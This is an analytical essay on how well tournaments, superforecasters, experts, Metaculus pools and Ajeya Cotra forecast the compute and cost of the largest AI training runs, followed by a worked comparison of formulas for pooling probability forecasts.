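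Commenters on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar's personal assessment of the forecasts, disagree about how much the timing of those forecasts excuses their low figures. One points out that participants made them before ChatGPT and before Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI. Another replies that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in 2019, about half of it in the form of computing, and that GPT-3 had then shown that larger models worked better. The reply seems stronger for the later dates, because secrecy about GPT-4 can explain a low figure for 2024 but not why the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a run costing more than $250 million by 2030.

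Discussion seems to have made the experts' forecasts worse. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on *Language models surprised us* (2023), noted that the experts started well above the superforecasters on question 46 and lowered their forecasts after debating them, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. When forecasters persuade each other of the same mistaken argument about data or budgets, taking the median of their forecasts does not remove the error.

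Some participants may also have misread the question. Several gave the secrecy of the most expensive experiments as a reason for a lower forecast, but the rules counted unreleased models. If no authoritative source existed, a panel of experts would decide the answer.

### Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by 2025

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had forecast the same quantity in 2020 and reached a very different answer. She estimated that the most expensive training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion, or $300 million in a conservative case. This was an input to her "biological anchors" report, which estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

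Cotra reasoned that $1 billion was consistent with OpenAI's 2018 trend and that a company like Google could easily afford it. She thought the largest runs were secret and 2–8 times as large as the public ones. In 2022 she lowered her probability of a billion-dollar run by 2025 because technology shares had fallen. A year later, in *Language models surprised us*, she wrote that the largest run would probably cross $1 billion by 2025 and that both groups in the tournament were "massively underestimating" future spending.

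Measured by the rental cost of the final run, the definition closest to Cotra's, her forecast for 2025 was much closer than the superforecasters'. The highest known cost that year was Grok 4's $490 million. Cotra's forecast was too high by 0.3 orders of magnitude, or 0.4 if Grok 4's cost is converted into the 2020 dollars she used. The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2030 imply about $42 million for 2025, which is too low by 1.1 orders of magnitude.

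Her advantage depends on the date, though. For the end of 2024, a forecast of $1 billion would have been too high by 0.6 to 0.9 orders of magnitude, and the superforecasters' forecast was too low by about as much. She had also thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but the known runs of those years cost far less.

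Counting the purchase price of the chips reverses the direction of Cotra's error. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would take about 100,000 chips for a 100-day run, and at roughly $30,000 each those chips would cost $3 billion. By that measure, Cotra was too low by 0.5 orders of magnitude and the superforecasters by almost 1.9. By rental cost, a billion-dollar run may still not have happened. GPT-6 Astra took twice as much compute as Grok 4, but chips have become cheaper, and Epoch's figures suggest it cost around $600 million.

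Cotra did less well on growth after 2025. She assumed that an AI company might spend $100 billion on a final training run by 2040, and worked backwards to a forecast that spending would double every two and a half years. Spending currently doubles about every seven months. Her forecast is much closer to this than the superforecasters' doubling time of 8.4 years, but growth so far has been much faster than either predicted.

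Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) compares Ajeya Cotra's model with six years of data and finds that her forecasts of willingness to spend and the price of compute were close. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. She expected about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%.

Errors of this size matter because other forecasts use these estimates as inputs. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model, its median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and spending growth contributed more to the delay than any other input she could compare. The same substitution in a similar model from Epoch moved the median from 2036 to 2065.

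Cotra's success on one question is weak evidence that single authors forecast better than panels. Many people published forecasts around 2020, and hers gets attention partly because it turned out well. Her method is more instructive than her score. She asked what companies could afford and would want to pay, so she expected growth even though recent costs looked flat.

### Whether more AI specialists would have helped

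About 32 superforecasters answered question 46, along with 14 to 21 experts, of whom only five or six specialised in AI. About a third of the experts came from other fields, such as biosecurity or nuclear weapons. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence of what people working on AI expected in 2022. A median of six answers is also noisy. If specialists' forecasts typically scatter by 0.5 orders of magnitude, the median of six will typically be about 0.25 orders of magnitude from the median of a large sample.

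The experts as a whole also forecast too low, which suggests that knowledge of the subject was not enough, but most of them were not AI specialists. Other AI questions in the tournament provide some evidence about specialists. These questions covered scores on three tests of language models and when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters, so they were less wrong but still thought those outcomes unlikely.

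Researchers seem to learn from such surprises. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted that the best model would score 13% on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022. The best model scored 50%. Steinhardt had expected an even lower score than the superforecasters did. A year later, results on that test and a broader one fell close to the middle of the ranges in his new forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that superforecasters still underestimated progress in the second year.

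More specialists would probably have raised the 2024 forecast, but not as high as the trend. For forecasting the next training run, the number of specialists may matter less than whether the panel has recently seen its earlier answers scored.

### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

In September 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts that had resolved by mid-2025, counting each date as a separate forecast. The resolved forecasts cover weapons, energy and climate technology as well as AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, discusses the mathematics and language tests in detail but gives no score for spending on training runs.

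Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts, which doesn't require knowing who is good at forecasting, improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the difference between an average participant and one who beats 84% of the others.

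The institute also compared the forecasts with two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend algorithm.

The institute's explanation is that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Neither description fits training compute, so an assumption of no change would do very badly for it, as it did for training costs in the table above. Trend extrapolation is the serious alternative to the panel's forecasts, and the panel's poor result against it probably applies to compute too.

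The climate questions suggest why. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The outcome was 0.01 million, about the same as in 2022. Participants wrongly expected a jump in carbon removal and a pause in the growth of training costs, and a general bias towards caution would explain only the second error. In both cases they departed from the recent trend for reasons that sounded good, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

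### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's next large panel has far more people who know about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who have answered monthly surveys since June 2025. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

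Two of the questions concern inputs to compute. The median expert expects AI's share of US electricity use to rise from a baseline of about 1% to 7% by 2030 and 12% by 2040. The median forecast for global private investment in AI is $260 billion a year by 2030, up from $130 billion in 2024. Nobody can score the 2030 forecasts yet.

The electricity forecast is compatible with continued rapid growth in compute. The United States uses about 4,200 terawatt-hours a year, so 7% is an average of roughly 34 gigawatts. Epoch's projection of training runs assumes about 100 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide in 2030, and a third of that could plausibly be running in the United States. The investment forecast, a seemingly slow doubling in six years, is less useful here because the data series behind the question leaves out data centres, hardware and the research budgets of the large technology companies,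 where most of the money for training goes.

The panel also combines forecasts differently. Each expert gives a median and a range, from which Murphy and colleagues estimate a full probability distribution. They then average the distributions, so that the pooled distribution reflects both how unsure each person is and how much people disagree. The variance, which is the squared standard deviation, splits into two parts:

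total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' central forecasts

Suppose one expert expects a run of 10^28 FLOP and another expects 10^29, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The variance within each forecast is 0.25. The central forecasts each lie 0.5 from their average, so the variance between them is also 0.25. The total variance is 0.5, which gives a pooled standard deviation of 0.71. Averaging the two forecasts percentile by percentile would give a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same as if the experts agreed.

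Across the panel's questions, 49% of the total variation comes from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts, almost the same split as in this example. If these are shares of variance, the pooled distribution is typically about 1.4 times as wide as a single expert's.

The 2022 tournament built its ranges from the median forecast at each percentile, so they left out most of the disagreement among forecasters. Widening the superforecasters' range for 2024 by a factor of 1.4 on the logarithmic scale would raise its top from $70 million to about $93 million, still below the lower estimate of the true cost. A wider range would have shown readers that the forecast was unreliable, but it would not have corrected an error that most of the panel shared.

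Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they didn't, they tended to expect less progress. This weakens the case that specialists would have made the 2022 forecasts more accurate, although the similarity may also mean that everyone now reads the same news about AI. By 2025 newspapers were reporting the cost of frontier runs, which had been specialist knowledge in 2022.

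### The 2025 pilot on a threefold acceleration

Better algorithms let developers get more from the same number of FLOP, so a forecast of physical compute alone can miss what matters to some users. In 2025 the institute and METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey on "effective compute", which combines physical compute with algorithmic progress. They surveyed eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters.

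Effective compute measures progress between two models as the increase in compute that would have produced the same improvement without new algorithms. If a later model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Comparing very different models this way is difficult, so the question relied on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge the models' relative economic value.

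Participants gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This is a demanding condition, because each year would need about three years' worth of growth. Astral Codex Ten gives Epoch's estimate of recent growth in effective compute as a factor of 10.7 a year, so the condition would require a factor of about 1,200 a year (10.7 cubed).

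The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Participants then gave a second forecast, assuming that AI systems would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most of the gap therefore came from disagreement about whether AI would reach that level, which can be tested well before 2029. Months of argument in the 2022 tournament had produced little agreement, so breaking a question into parts like this looks like a better use of a panel's time.

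The two groups still disagreed widely about what such an acceleration would do to society. The experts' median probability for each of four extreme outcomes, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year, was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap.

Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely. They expected any speed-up to come mainly from post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant or agent. Their answers give little reason to forecast FLOP above the existing trend for the largest training run. The answers are also fragile, because a median of eight is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, METR warns that participants differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and only one of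 the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science.

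## Metaculus and RAND questions on the largest training run

The 2022 panels forecast the cost of training runs, and so forecast FLOP only indirectly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has asked for the FLOP figure directly, and in one tournament it asked two separate pools of people. The site is a prediction poll, in which participants state probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, and a formula combines their answers. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* distinguishes the site from prediction markets such as Kalshi because its participants don't trade contracts.

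### The Our World in Data tournament

Our World in Data, a website that charts global statistics, gets its figures on training compute from Epoch AI. In October 2022 Metaculus opened a tournament on 30 statistics of the kind the site charts, from nuclear warheads to rice yields, with money from the FTX Future Fund. One was the largest amount of compute used in a training run. Participants forecast each statistic for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122.

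According to Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, the public tournament was open to the site's community of more than 2,000 forecasters, and an average of 19 answered each question. The prizes were $8,000 for accuracy on the 2023 values, another $8,000 for 2025, and $4,000 for useful comments on the later dates. Metaculus also hired nearly 20 Pro Forecasters to answer 20 of the questions, with at least ten answering each. Pros must have scored in the top 2% of the site's users and have forecast at least 75 questions that later resolved. They also need a year's experience and a history of forecasting on a range of subjects and explaining their forecasts.

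Fewer members of the public took part than Metaculus users had expected. In *The Forecasting Our World In Data Tournament has launched!*, Metaculus asked how many people would answer at least half of the questions. The median guess was 43, but only 21 people did.

### Weighting by recency and by past accuracy

Metaculus normally displays the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Suppose five people forecast the largest run, and their answers, from oldest to newest, are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 times 10^25 FLOP. The plain median is 3×10^25. If the forecasts have weights of 1 to 5 in the same order (illustrative values, not Metaculus's own), the weights add up to 15. The weighted median is the forecast at which the running total of weights, counted from the lowest forecast up, passes half of that, or 7.5. The total is 6 at the third forecast and 10 at the fourth, so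 the weighted median is 6×10^25.

Giving recent forecasts more weight helps when news arrives, because people who have stopped visiting the site don't update their forecasts. But it also gives a careless newcomer more influence than someone who researched the question last month.

The site's other formula, the Metaculus Prediction, gives more weight to forecasters with better records. According to Metaculus, it also extremizes, moving the pooled probability away from 50%, because averaging makes pools too cautious. For questions that resolved in 2021, the two formulas had nearly the same Brier score, 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the Community Prediction. On AI questions the gap has been much larger, at 0.168 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.237 for the Community Prediction, which is barely better than always answering 50%. All these scores are for yes-or-no questions,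 so they don't show whether weighting by past accuracy helps when forecasting an amount such as FLOP.

For the tournament, Metaculus reported the accuracy-weighted Metaculus Prediction for public forecasters and a plain median for the Pros. The two results therefore differ in how the forecasts were combined as well as in who made them.

### Both pools forecast too little compute

Metaculus published the forecasts on 1 February 2023, six weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. A language model transcribed the compute medians in the table from charts in the published report, so the values may contain small errors. They are consistent with the report's text, which gives an expected doubling time of around ten months. The Pros' two medians imply a doubling time of 11 months and the public's imply 10.

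The table compares the medians with two trend lines. Both start from Minerva, a Google language model from June 2022 whose training run, at about 2.7×10^24 FLOP, was the largest known when the tournament opened.

| Forecast | End of 2023 (FLOP) | Error | End of 2025 (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro Forecasters | 6.5×10^24 | 0.9 | 2.9×10^25 | 1.2 |
| Public pool | 1.3×10^25 | 0.6 | 6.6×10^25 | 0.9 |
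| Trend, doubling every 10 months | 9.4×10^24 | 0.7 | 5.0×10^25 | 1.0 |
| Trend, doubling every 6 months | 2.2×10^25 | 0.4 | 3.5×10^26 | 0.2 |
| Largest known run | 5×10^25 | | 5×10^26 | |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, and every forecast was too low. For 2025, the Pros' forecast was too low by a factor of 17 and the public's by a factor of nearly 8. The 2023 errors depend on Gemini Ultra, which Google announced that December. If GPT-4 had still been the largest run at the end of 2023, the Pros' forecast would have been too low by 0.5 and the public's by 0.2.

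Sevilla and colleagues had also found a ten-month doubling time for exceptionally large models, and here too it did worse than their six-month rate for models in general.

The starting point contributed just as much to the error. Metaculus reports that forecasters thought a model larger than Minerva was likely in 2023 but not guaranteed. They expected GPT-4 by the end of that year and knew that its compute was not public. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the question opened, using about eight times as much compute as Minerva. The Pros' median for the end of 2023 was less than a third of the compute GPT-4 had already used. If they had known GPT-4's compute and applied the same ten-month doubling time from August 2022, they would have forecast 3.4×10^26 FLOP for the end of 2025, only 0.2 orders of magnitude too low.

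So the pools would have come close if they had known one number that OpenAI had, even without a better theory of AI progress. No aggregation rule can recover a fact that nobody in the pool knows, but a forecaster can allow for missing information by assuming that the true record is somewhat higher than the public one, as Ajeya Cotra did in 2020.

Forecasters also expected growth in training compute to eventually slow to the rate at which chips get cheaper, perhaps starting between 2025 and 2040. One Pro estimated that rate at a factor of 1.35 a year, which means compute would take more than two years to double.

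### Comparing the Pros with the public

The public pool was closer at both dates, by 0.3 and 0.4 orders of magnitude, but this is weak evidence that it forecasts better. Both pools were too low, so the higher one had to be closer, and any 2025 outcome above 4.4×10^25 would have favoured the public pool. The two dates are also not independent tests, because forecasters who expected fast growth by 2023 mostly expected it by 2025 too.

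A gap of this size could also be due to chance. If individual forecasts scatter by about 0.5 orders of magnitude, the medians of a group of 10 and a group of 19 drawn from the same population will differ by 0.36 or more about one time in seven. If the gap is real, it might come from the accuracy weights rather than from the forecasters. Metaculus would have to apply both formulas to both groups to separate these two effects.

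The Pros were slightly more accurate than the public on another Metaculus question in the tournament, which asked for the speed of the fastest supercomputer in the TOP500 ranking. The medians for 2025, from the same transcription, were 4.1×10^18 FLOP per second for the Pros and 4.5×10^18 for the public. The fastest machine, El Capitan, reached 1.8×10^18, so both pools were too high by about 0.4 orders of magnitude. The public pool gave the higher 2025 forecast on both questions, which made it less accurate on this one but more accurate on the earlier one.

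The error that the two pools shared is a more reliable finding than the gap between them. The error was 0.9 to 1.2 orders of magnitude, about three times the gap, and averaging the two forecasts for 2025 would still have left an error of 1.1 orders of magnitude. The superforecasters in the 2022 expert tournament, who were chosen for their general forecasting record, made much the same mistake, with an implied forecast of 2.5×10^25 FLOP for 2024.

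Discussion may have made it more common, as it seems to have done in the expert tournament. Metaculus found that forecasters, especially the Pros, most often cited each other's comments and revised their own forecasts, which sometimes brought the group closer together. Sharing comments helps when one person has noticed, say, that new supercomputers take months to reach full speed, but it cannot reveal information that a company keeps secret.

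### The question in petaFLOPS-days

Metaculus had been asking about training compute since January 2021 in a different unit, the petaFLOPS-day. A petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP (Our World in Data, 2026), so a machine running at one petaFLOP per second for a day performs 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64×10^19 FLOP, or one petaFLOPS-day. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) asked what the record would be by several deadlines and drew 77 forecasters.

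In October 2024 Metaculus displayed a median forecast of about 17,000 petaFLOPS-days beside a result of 321,000, almost certainly because a display fault paired the forecast for one deadline with the result for another. The mismatch makes the forecast look wrong by 1.3 orders of magnitude. The page for the individual deadline shows the same forecast with a result of 13,500. The forecast's score is 26.7 in both places, on a scale where spreading probability evenly over the range scores zero. The forecast's upper quartile was only 37,000, so a result of 321,000 would have produced a much worse score.

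The results can be dated by converting them to FLOP. The 13,500 petaFLOPS-days result is 1.2×10^24 FLOP, which matches Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021. Google's PaLM passed that figure in April 2022, so the deadline probably fell between those months. The 31,700 result is 2.7×10^24 FLOP, which matches Minerva. The 321,000 result is 2.8×10^25 FLOP, a little above Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, so it must belong to a later deadline.

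When correctly paired, the forecast was 1.5×10^24 FLOP and the outcome was 1.2×10^24, an error of 0.1 orders of magnitude. This is a good result, but the question was easy because the developers had announced the model that determined the outcome, and some forecasters may have seen the announcement before giving their final answers.

The forecast for the most distant deadline is harder to defend. In October 2024 its median was 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days, or 6.2×10^27 FLOP, and its quartiles were 6×10^26 and 9.5×10^28 FLOP. Metaculus scheduled the last resolution for the end of 2030. If that is the deadline, the median implies that the record will grow only about sixfold from GPT-6 Astra in more than four years, doubling about every 19 months. Epoch estimates that power and chip supplies would permit a run of 2×10^29 FLOP by 2030, which is above the upper quartile.

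### The most expensive run by year

In *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, Metaculus users will_aldred and Lawrence asked for the cost of the largest run in 2023, 2024, 2026 and 2030. Only 25 people submitted forecasts, 17 of them for 2023. The table gives the medians that can be compared with an outcome, along with the correctly paired compute forecast.

| Quantity | When the pool gave this median | Year forecast | Median | Outcome | Error |
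|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | By early 2022 | Around the start of 2022 | 1.5×10^24 FLOP | 1.2×10^24 FLOP | 0.1 (too high) |
| Cost | By the close of the 2023 question | 2023 | $128 million | $178 million | 0.1 (too low) |
| Cost | Late December 2024 | 2024 | $368 million | $120–250 million | 0.2–0.5 (too high) |
| Cost | Late December 2024 | 2026 | $873 million | About $600 million so far | 0.2 (too high) |

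Metaculus used $178 million to resolve the 2023 question. The forecast of $128 million was about 7% above the rough estimate of $120 million for Gemini Ultra. The range for 2024 uses the same two estimates as the comparison with the expert panels, and the 2026 figure is a rough cost estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

These errors are much smaller than those in the Our World in Data tournament, and the most obvious reason is timing. The pool gave its 2024 forecast in the last days of 2024, after two years of news about spending on AI, while the tournament's forecasts for 2025 were almost three years old when the year ended. The table suggests that a pool that keeps updating can stay fairly close to the record. It doesn't show that Metaculus users are better at forecasting costs than the superforecasters of 2022, who answered two years earlier.

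The 2026 forecast is the exception, since the pool made it two years ahead and it still looks close. That may be partly because of the slowdown since Grok 4 and partly because the top marked value on the answer scale was $1 billion. The scale ruined the 2030 question, where the median was at or near that limit, because a forecaster who expected $2 billion had to give the same answer as one who expected $50 billion. Grok 4's cost had already reached half the limit by July 2025.

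### Resolving questions about undisclosed compute

A correct forecast can go unscored if the official source needed to resolve the question disappears. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had taken at least 10^26 FLOP to train. The pool of 32 forecasters gave this a 90% chance. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that required developers to report runs of that size. The loss of the reporting system is the likely reason for the annulment.

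Grok 4 used five times the threshold amount less than six months later. The forecasters were therefore right about the training run, though they may have been wrong to assume that the government would keep tracking training compute. Their Brier score would have been 0.01 if the question had resolved "yes", and 0.81 if it had stayed open and resolved "no" for lack of an official finding. Annulment prevented the worse score but also removed the question from the track record. Published accuracy figures leave out questions whose data source failed, as happens with questions about training compute.

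Questions in the Our World in Data tournament usually resolved to the earliest credible figure that the website reported, regardless of later revisions. If the data stopped, Metaculus could use another source or declare the question ambiguous. Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022) closes at the start of 2123 and is scheduled to resolve in April 2124, which leaves 15 months for the final figure to arrive.

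Resolving a question by the first published figure works well for world population, where revisions are small, but an early compute estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* marks which figures come from developers and which Epoch has estimated. When developers disclose nothing, people answering such a question are forecasting what Epoch will publish, which can differ from the compute actually used. Knowing Epoch's methods therefore helps them more than having their own guess at the true figure.

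The RAND question on a run of 10^27 FLOP, which opened in September 2025, has the most careful rules of this group. A statement by the developer takes priority, followed by Epoch's estimate. If Epoch stops publishing estimates, RAND's staff will consult other researchers. The model must have a publication date before 1 June 2027. If it appears without a compute figure, RAND waits for Epoch's estimate, then resolves the question as of the model's publication date and discards any forecasts made after that date. Otherwise people could earn good scores by forecasting "yes" after the model was published but before Epoch confirmed its compute.

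The rules also ignore Epoch's confidence labels, so a speculative estimate counts as much as a firm one. This matters a lot when the record is close to 10^27. Suppose Epoch estimates 9×10^26 for GPT-6 Astra and is 90% sure that the true figure is within a factor of 3. If the error is normally distributed on a log scale, its standard deviation is 0.29 orders of magnitude. The threshold is only 0.05 orders of magnitude above the estimate, so there would be about a 44% chance that the run had passed 10^27. The question would still not resolve "yes" on the basis of that model, but it would if Epoch's estimate were 1.1×10^27, which the same evidence could support almost as well.

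RAND will void the question if new information shows that a model published before the question opened had already used 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 is the obvious candidate, at an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP. With the same factor-of-3 uncertainty, there is roughly a 15% chance that its true compute exceeded the threshold, but this would affect the question only if xAI or Epoch published a new figure.

RAND asks for separate probabilities for American and non-American developers. These need not add up to 100% because both can succeed. In mid-December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus of 81% for an American developer and 55% for a non-American one.

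The first of these now looks too low. GPT-6 Astra has come close to the threshold months before the deadline, and any slightly larger American model published by the end of May would be enough. The main uncertainties are whether a developer will publish such a model in time and what figure Epoch will give it.

The 55% is harder to justify. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion parameters active for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the six-FLOP rule gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Growing fivefold a year from there, DeepSeek would reach 1.6×10^26 by June 2027, a sixth of the threshold. Other developers outside the United States may have started with more compute, but to reach the threshold, one of them would need about six times as much as DeepSeek or much faster growth.

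There is also a gap between the two categories. The suggested filter in the rules for American models selects entries in Epoch's database whose country is exactly the United States. The filter for the rest selects entries that do not include the United States. A model that Epoch credits to both an American and a British organisation would appear in neither list, and RAND's staff would have to decide where it belongs.

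## Pooling formulas tested against one another

The 81% that RAND showed for an American run of 10^27 FLOP is a pooled figure, and another formula would have given a different result from the same individual answers. How much the formula matters depends on what the forecasters know and how much of that knowledge they share.

### The formulas on one set of forecasts

Suppose five people give probabilities of 50, 70, 80, 90 and 95% that a training run will pass 10^27 FLOP by some date. The mean, (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n, is 77%. The median is the middle answer, 80%, and it would stay at 80% if the most confident person had said 99.9%.

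The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), so 80% becomes 4 (four to one in favour). It then multiplies the n odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. Here the odds are 1, 2.33, 4, 9 and 19. Their product is 1,596 and its fifth root is 4.37, which gives a probability of 4.37/5.37, or about 81%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so the method is also called log-odds averaging or logarithmic pooling.

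An accuracy-weighted pool gives each forecaster a weight wᵢ based on past performance, with the weights adding to 1. It takes either the weighted mean, Σwᵢpᵢ, or the weighted average of the log-odds. If the person who said 50% had four times the weight of each other forecaster, the mean would fall to 67% and the geometric mean of odds to 72%.

Extremizing raises the pooled odds to a power a > 1. With a = 1.5, odds of 4.37 become 9.14, and the forecast rises from 81% to 90%. Applied to a mean or median probability p, the same step gives pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). A power below 1 moves the pooled forecast towards 50%.

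| Formula | Pooled forecast | Brier score if the run happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 77% | 0.053 | 0.593 |
| Median | 80% | 0.040 | 0.640 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 81% | 0.035 | 0.662 |
| Same, with a = 1.5 | 90% | 0.010 | 0.813 |
| Average of the five people's own scores | | 0.079 | 0.619 |

The mean scores better than the average individual whether or not the run happens. This is true of any set of forecasts, because squaring penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which pools repeated runs of an AI system, points out that this guarantee does not extend to averaging log-odds. In the table, the geometric mean of odds does worse than the average individual when the run does not happen. Extremizing to 90% is riskier, and gives a better expected score than the mean only if events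 like this one happen more than about 84% of the time.

### Averaging odds or averaging probabilities

The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to very low and very high forecasts. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, finds nothing, gives that bed 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. A second expert does the same with the second bed. Together, their evidence nearly proves that the monster is under the third bed, but the arithmetic mean gives that bed only 50%, while the geometric pool gives it about 95%. The same would happen if two forecasters were guessing which of three companies will first reach 10^27 FLOP, and each had inside knowledge that ruled out a different company.

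*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues instead for taking the mean of the probabilities. If two experts put an event at 1% and 10%, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and the mean gives 5.5%. If one expert is right and nobody can tell which, the mean is correct, because the chance of the event is half of 1% plus half of 10%. Disagreements about compute are sometimes of this kind. When people disagree about whether power shortages will stop growth in 2028, at most one of their accounts will come true, so the accounts don't each supply part of the answer.

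The geometric mean of odds handles news more consistently than the mean. Suppose a large chip order doubles everyone's odds in the five-person example. The geometric mean rises from 81% to 90%, whether people update their own forecasts before pooling or update the pooled figure afterwards. The mean rises to 86% in the first case and 87% in the second. That gap is small, and the two formulas themselves usually differ by three percentage points or less when all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%.

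### Separate evidence, shared evidence and the coin

Log-odds are a natural scale for evidence because, under Bayes' rule, a forecaster's log-odds equal their starting log-odds plus the strength of their evidence. Averaging log-odds therefore averages the strength of everyone's evidence. Neyman uses the example of a coin to explain why one would average the evidence when adding it up seems more sensible.

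No formula that uses only experts' probabilities can always give the correct pooled forecast, because that forecast also depends on how much of their evidence is shared. Suppose two experts forecast whether a coin will land heads tomorrow. They think every value of its bias is equally likely, so both start at 50%. Each then sees one earlier flip land heads and raises their forecast to 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the correct pooled forecast is 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the correct pooled forecast is 3/4.

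In the second case, the pooled odds of 2 must be raised to a power of about 1.6 to reach the correct odds of 3. If ten experts had each seen a different flip come up heads, the correct forecast would be 11/12, which would require a power of 3.5. When the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome, the correct power equals the number of experts. The power is lower for the coin flips because they all reflect the same unknown bias.

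Sometimes the pooled forecast should move towards 50%, which *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) calls anti-extremizing. In one of the paper's examples, two analysts start at 50% on whether the next borrower will default, and each sees the records of two past loans. The first sees two defaults and forecasts 75%. The second sees one default and one repayment and stays at 50%. The mean of their forecasts is 62.5%.

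If the analysts saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, so the correct forecast is 67% and the mean is too cautious. But if both analysts saw one of the same loans, that loan must have defaulted, because the first analyst saw only defaults. There are then three loans and two defaults, so the correct forecast is 60% and the mean is too extreme.

Their more general model shows roughly how quickly the case for extremizing weakens as forecasters' information becomes more correlated. If k forecasters have equally good information with correlation ρ, the weights on their forecasts, after a transformation similar to log-odds, add up to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). For ten forecasters, the total is 10 when ρ is 0, 1.8 when it is 0.5 and 1.1 when it is 0.9. People who forecast compute from the same Epoch database and the same announcements probably have information correlated at close to 0.9,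 so extremizing would help little.

Overconfidence is another reason to limit how far a pooled forecast is pushed away from 50%. In *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the correct power for two people with separate evidence is 2/k if both report log-odds k times too large. The power is 2 if they report their evidence accurately and 1 if they double it. If they more than double it, the power is below 1 and the pool should move towards 50%.

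Lichtendahl and colleagues also argue that extremizing should push a forecast away from the base rate rather than from 50%. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so a forecast of 30% there already reflects evidence of rain. The standard formula with a power of 1.5 would lower it to 22%, moving it back toward the base rate. A threshold that no run has crossed has no obvious base rate, though the probability implied by the growth trend could serve as one.

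### Contests on geopolitical questions

Most of the evidence for extremizing comes from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began funding in 2010. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Its formula takes the geometric mean of odds and raises it to a power fitted to the data. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, this formula had a better Brier score than the mean, the median, the plain logarithmic pool and a more elaborate correction of the mean. It did better even though the forecasts did not follow the statistical distribution that its derivation assumes.

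A power of 2 worked well in that data, but values from about 1.2 to 3.9 were plausible. Those two extremes would change the 81% in the five-person example to 85% and more than 99%, respectively. Sixty-nine questions are too few to determine the best power, even for geopolitics.

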